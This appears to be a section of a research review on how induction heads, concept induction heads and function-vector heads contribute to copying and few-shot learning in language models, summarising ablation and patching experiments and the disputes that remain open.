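Suppose a tokeniser splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the word occurs in a random sequence that then repeats. Just before the second "waxwing", an ordinary induction head should promote "w". Feucht and colleagues looked for heads whose output at that position also made the model more likely to predict "ax" after "w". They patched each head's output into a prompt whose first half had different tokens. A head with this effect seems to carry information about the whole word, so they call it a concept induction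 head. Heads that promote the next random token are token induction heads. When random tokens replaced the words, no head's effect on the token after next was more than a third as large, so the concept heads don't seem to copy arbitrary runs of tokens.

Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. In Llama 2 7B, when the next word was "windowpane", token heads attended to its first piece and concept heads to its last, where earlier research suggests that models gather a word's meaning. Heads' scores for token copying and concept copying were uncorrelated in the four models that Feucht and colleagues tested, although some heads did a little of both.

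They then gave the models a list of ten words followed by a parallel list to complete, and replaced the outputs of one kind of head with averages. In Llama 2 7B, the main results were as follows:

| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

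Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. A model can still copy English words after either removal because the other route remains. With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. The models could evidently still carry over the meaning after losing some of the exact wording.

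Concept heads also differ from function-vector heads. Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and put them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they moved function-vector heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. Concept heads therefore seem to supply the meaning to be translated, while function-vector heads seem to supply the output language. The distinction isn't perfect, because in both Llama models the same head ranked first on both scores.

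A test with random tokens would find the token heads but largely miss the concept heads. Olsson and colleagues were right that models copy loosely as well as exactly, but their three examples suggested too strongly that the same heads do both. Removing only the heads that score well on random tokens could also make induction in the broad sense look less important than it is.

### Measuring both abilities in the same models

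Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated Yin and Steinhardt's comparison in three models that reached the same depth in different ways. One was an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. The "grown" model started with four layers. The researchers repeatedly duplicated a block of four until the model had 36, and each copy then trained separately. The "looped" model had 28 distinct layers but applied eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

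In every model, removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot tasks, and removing induction heads did more damage to the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt's main finding therefore holds across these designs. But the score, as a difference between two losses, can miss harm that affects early and late tokens equally. Suppose removing each kind of head has these effects:

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at the 50th token | Rise in loss at the 500th token | Fall in the score |
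|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Removing the function-vector heads does more harm at both positions, yet judging by the score, only induction heads would seem to matter. Kapl and colleagues found something similar when they removed 9 percent of the heads in the ordinary model. The harm from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off as the text went on, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. Even so, function-vector heads still mattered more for late tokens in a text of 4,096 tokens. Induction heads overtook them only in the grown and looped models.

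Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. The looped model scored better than the ordinary one because its loss fell more between early and late tokens, but its loss started higher and was still higher at the end of the text.

Few-shot learning also involves more than one ability, because some tasks require copying. Bajaj and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models lists of 14 letters. Each list except the last was followed by an exact copy, and the model had to reproduce the last one. Removing induction heads hurt performance on this task more than removing random heads did. The answers in Crosbie and Shutova's "Foo" and "Bar" tasks also appear in the prompt. Both results are consistent with the finding that function-vector heads matter more when the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge.

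Bajaj and colleagues also looked at a simpler kind of recall. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability of every word in the list coming next. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma favoured the word that had followed the repeated one, as induction would predict. Removing more of the highest-scoring induction heads made this preference weaker:

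| Instruction-tuned model | Probability of that word with 1 induction head removed (%) | With 100 removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4.30 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Removing 100 random heads raised the probability in every model except the base version of Gemma, so the drop wasn't a general effect of removing heads. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that other heads may normally compete with this kind of recall. Llama had almost no preference to begin with, even though it has heads with high induction scores. Probabilities of 4 percent and 0.4 percent are also far from confident copying. A single repeated word in a random list seems to give a model only weak evidence that the list is starting again.

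### What is still in dispute

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using different measures. The score that Olsson and colleagues used mostly reflects copying, which depends heavily on induction heads. Few-shot tasks that require a new answer depend more on function-vector heads. Researchers still disagree about how these heads develop, what to call them and how far the results extend.

Yin and Steinhardt found evidence from training that some function-vector heads develop out of induction heads, while Şahin and colleagues found function-vector heads in a model that never had many strong induction heads. Both could be true, because a head might usually pass through an induction stage, since copying helps predict ordinary text so early in training, but be able to reach the same function without it. The Hapax model can't show whether the induction stage is necessary, because it retained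 some copying and a few induction heads might be enough. A decisive experiment would have to prevent prefix matching altogether while leaving the training data and the rest of the loss unchanged.

The meaning of "induction" is harder to settle by experiment. Feucht and colleagues cite work by Yang and others that calls function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads", because they seem to complete patterns over abstract variables instead of tokens. If that counts as induction, Olsson and colleagues' broad hypothesis can be kept in a revised form. But the definition then covers heads that don't copy random sequences and that attend to different tokens, and nearly any head that helps a model follow examples might qualify. The random-token definition is narrow, but it makes the hypothesis falsifiable, and a broader definition would need a test that excludes some useful heads to do the same.

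It is also uncertain how the balance changes with model size and design. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads became more important for few-shot tasks as models grew, but the largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters. Saldaña Ulloa compared the highest induction score in each of eight small models with how much the model gained from context. The rank correlation was 0.57, but with so few models this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.139).

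How much a model relies on induction heads may depend as much on its design as on its size. Removing a large share of these heads reduced few-shot performance more in Kapl and colleagues' grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. The grown model's 12 strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them came from two heads that were already doing induction before any layers were duplicated. A model's reliance on induction heads may therefore depend partly on which heads happened to be in the layers its designers copied.
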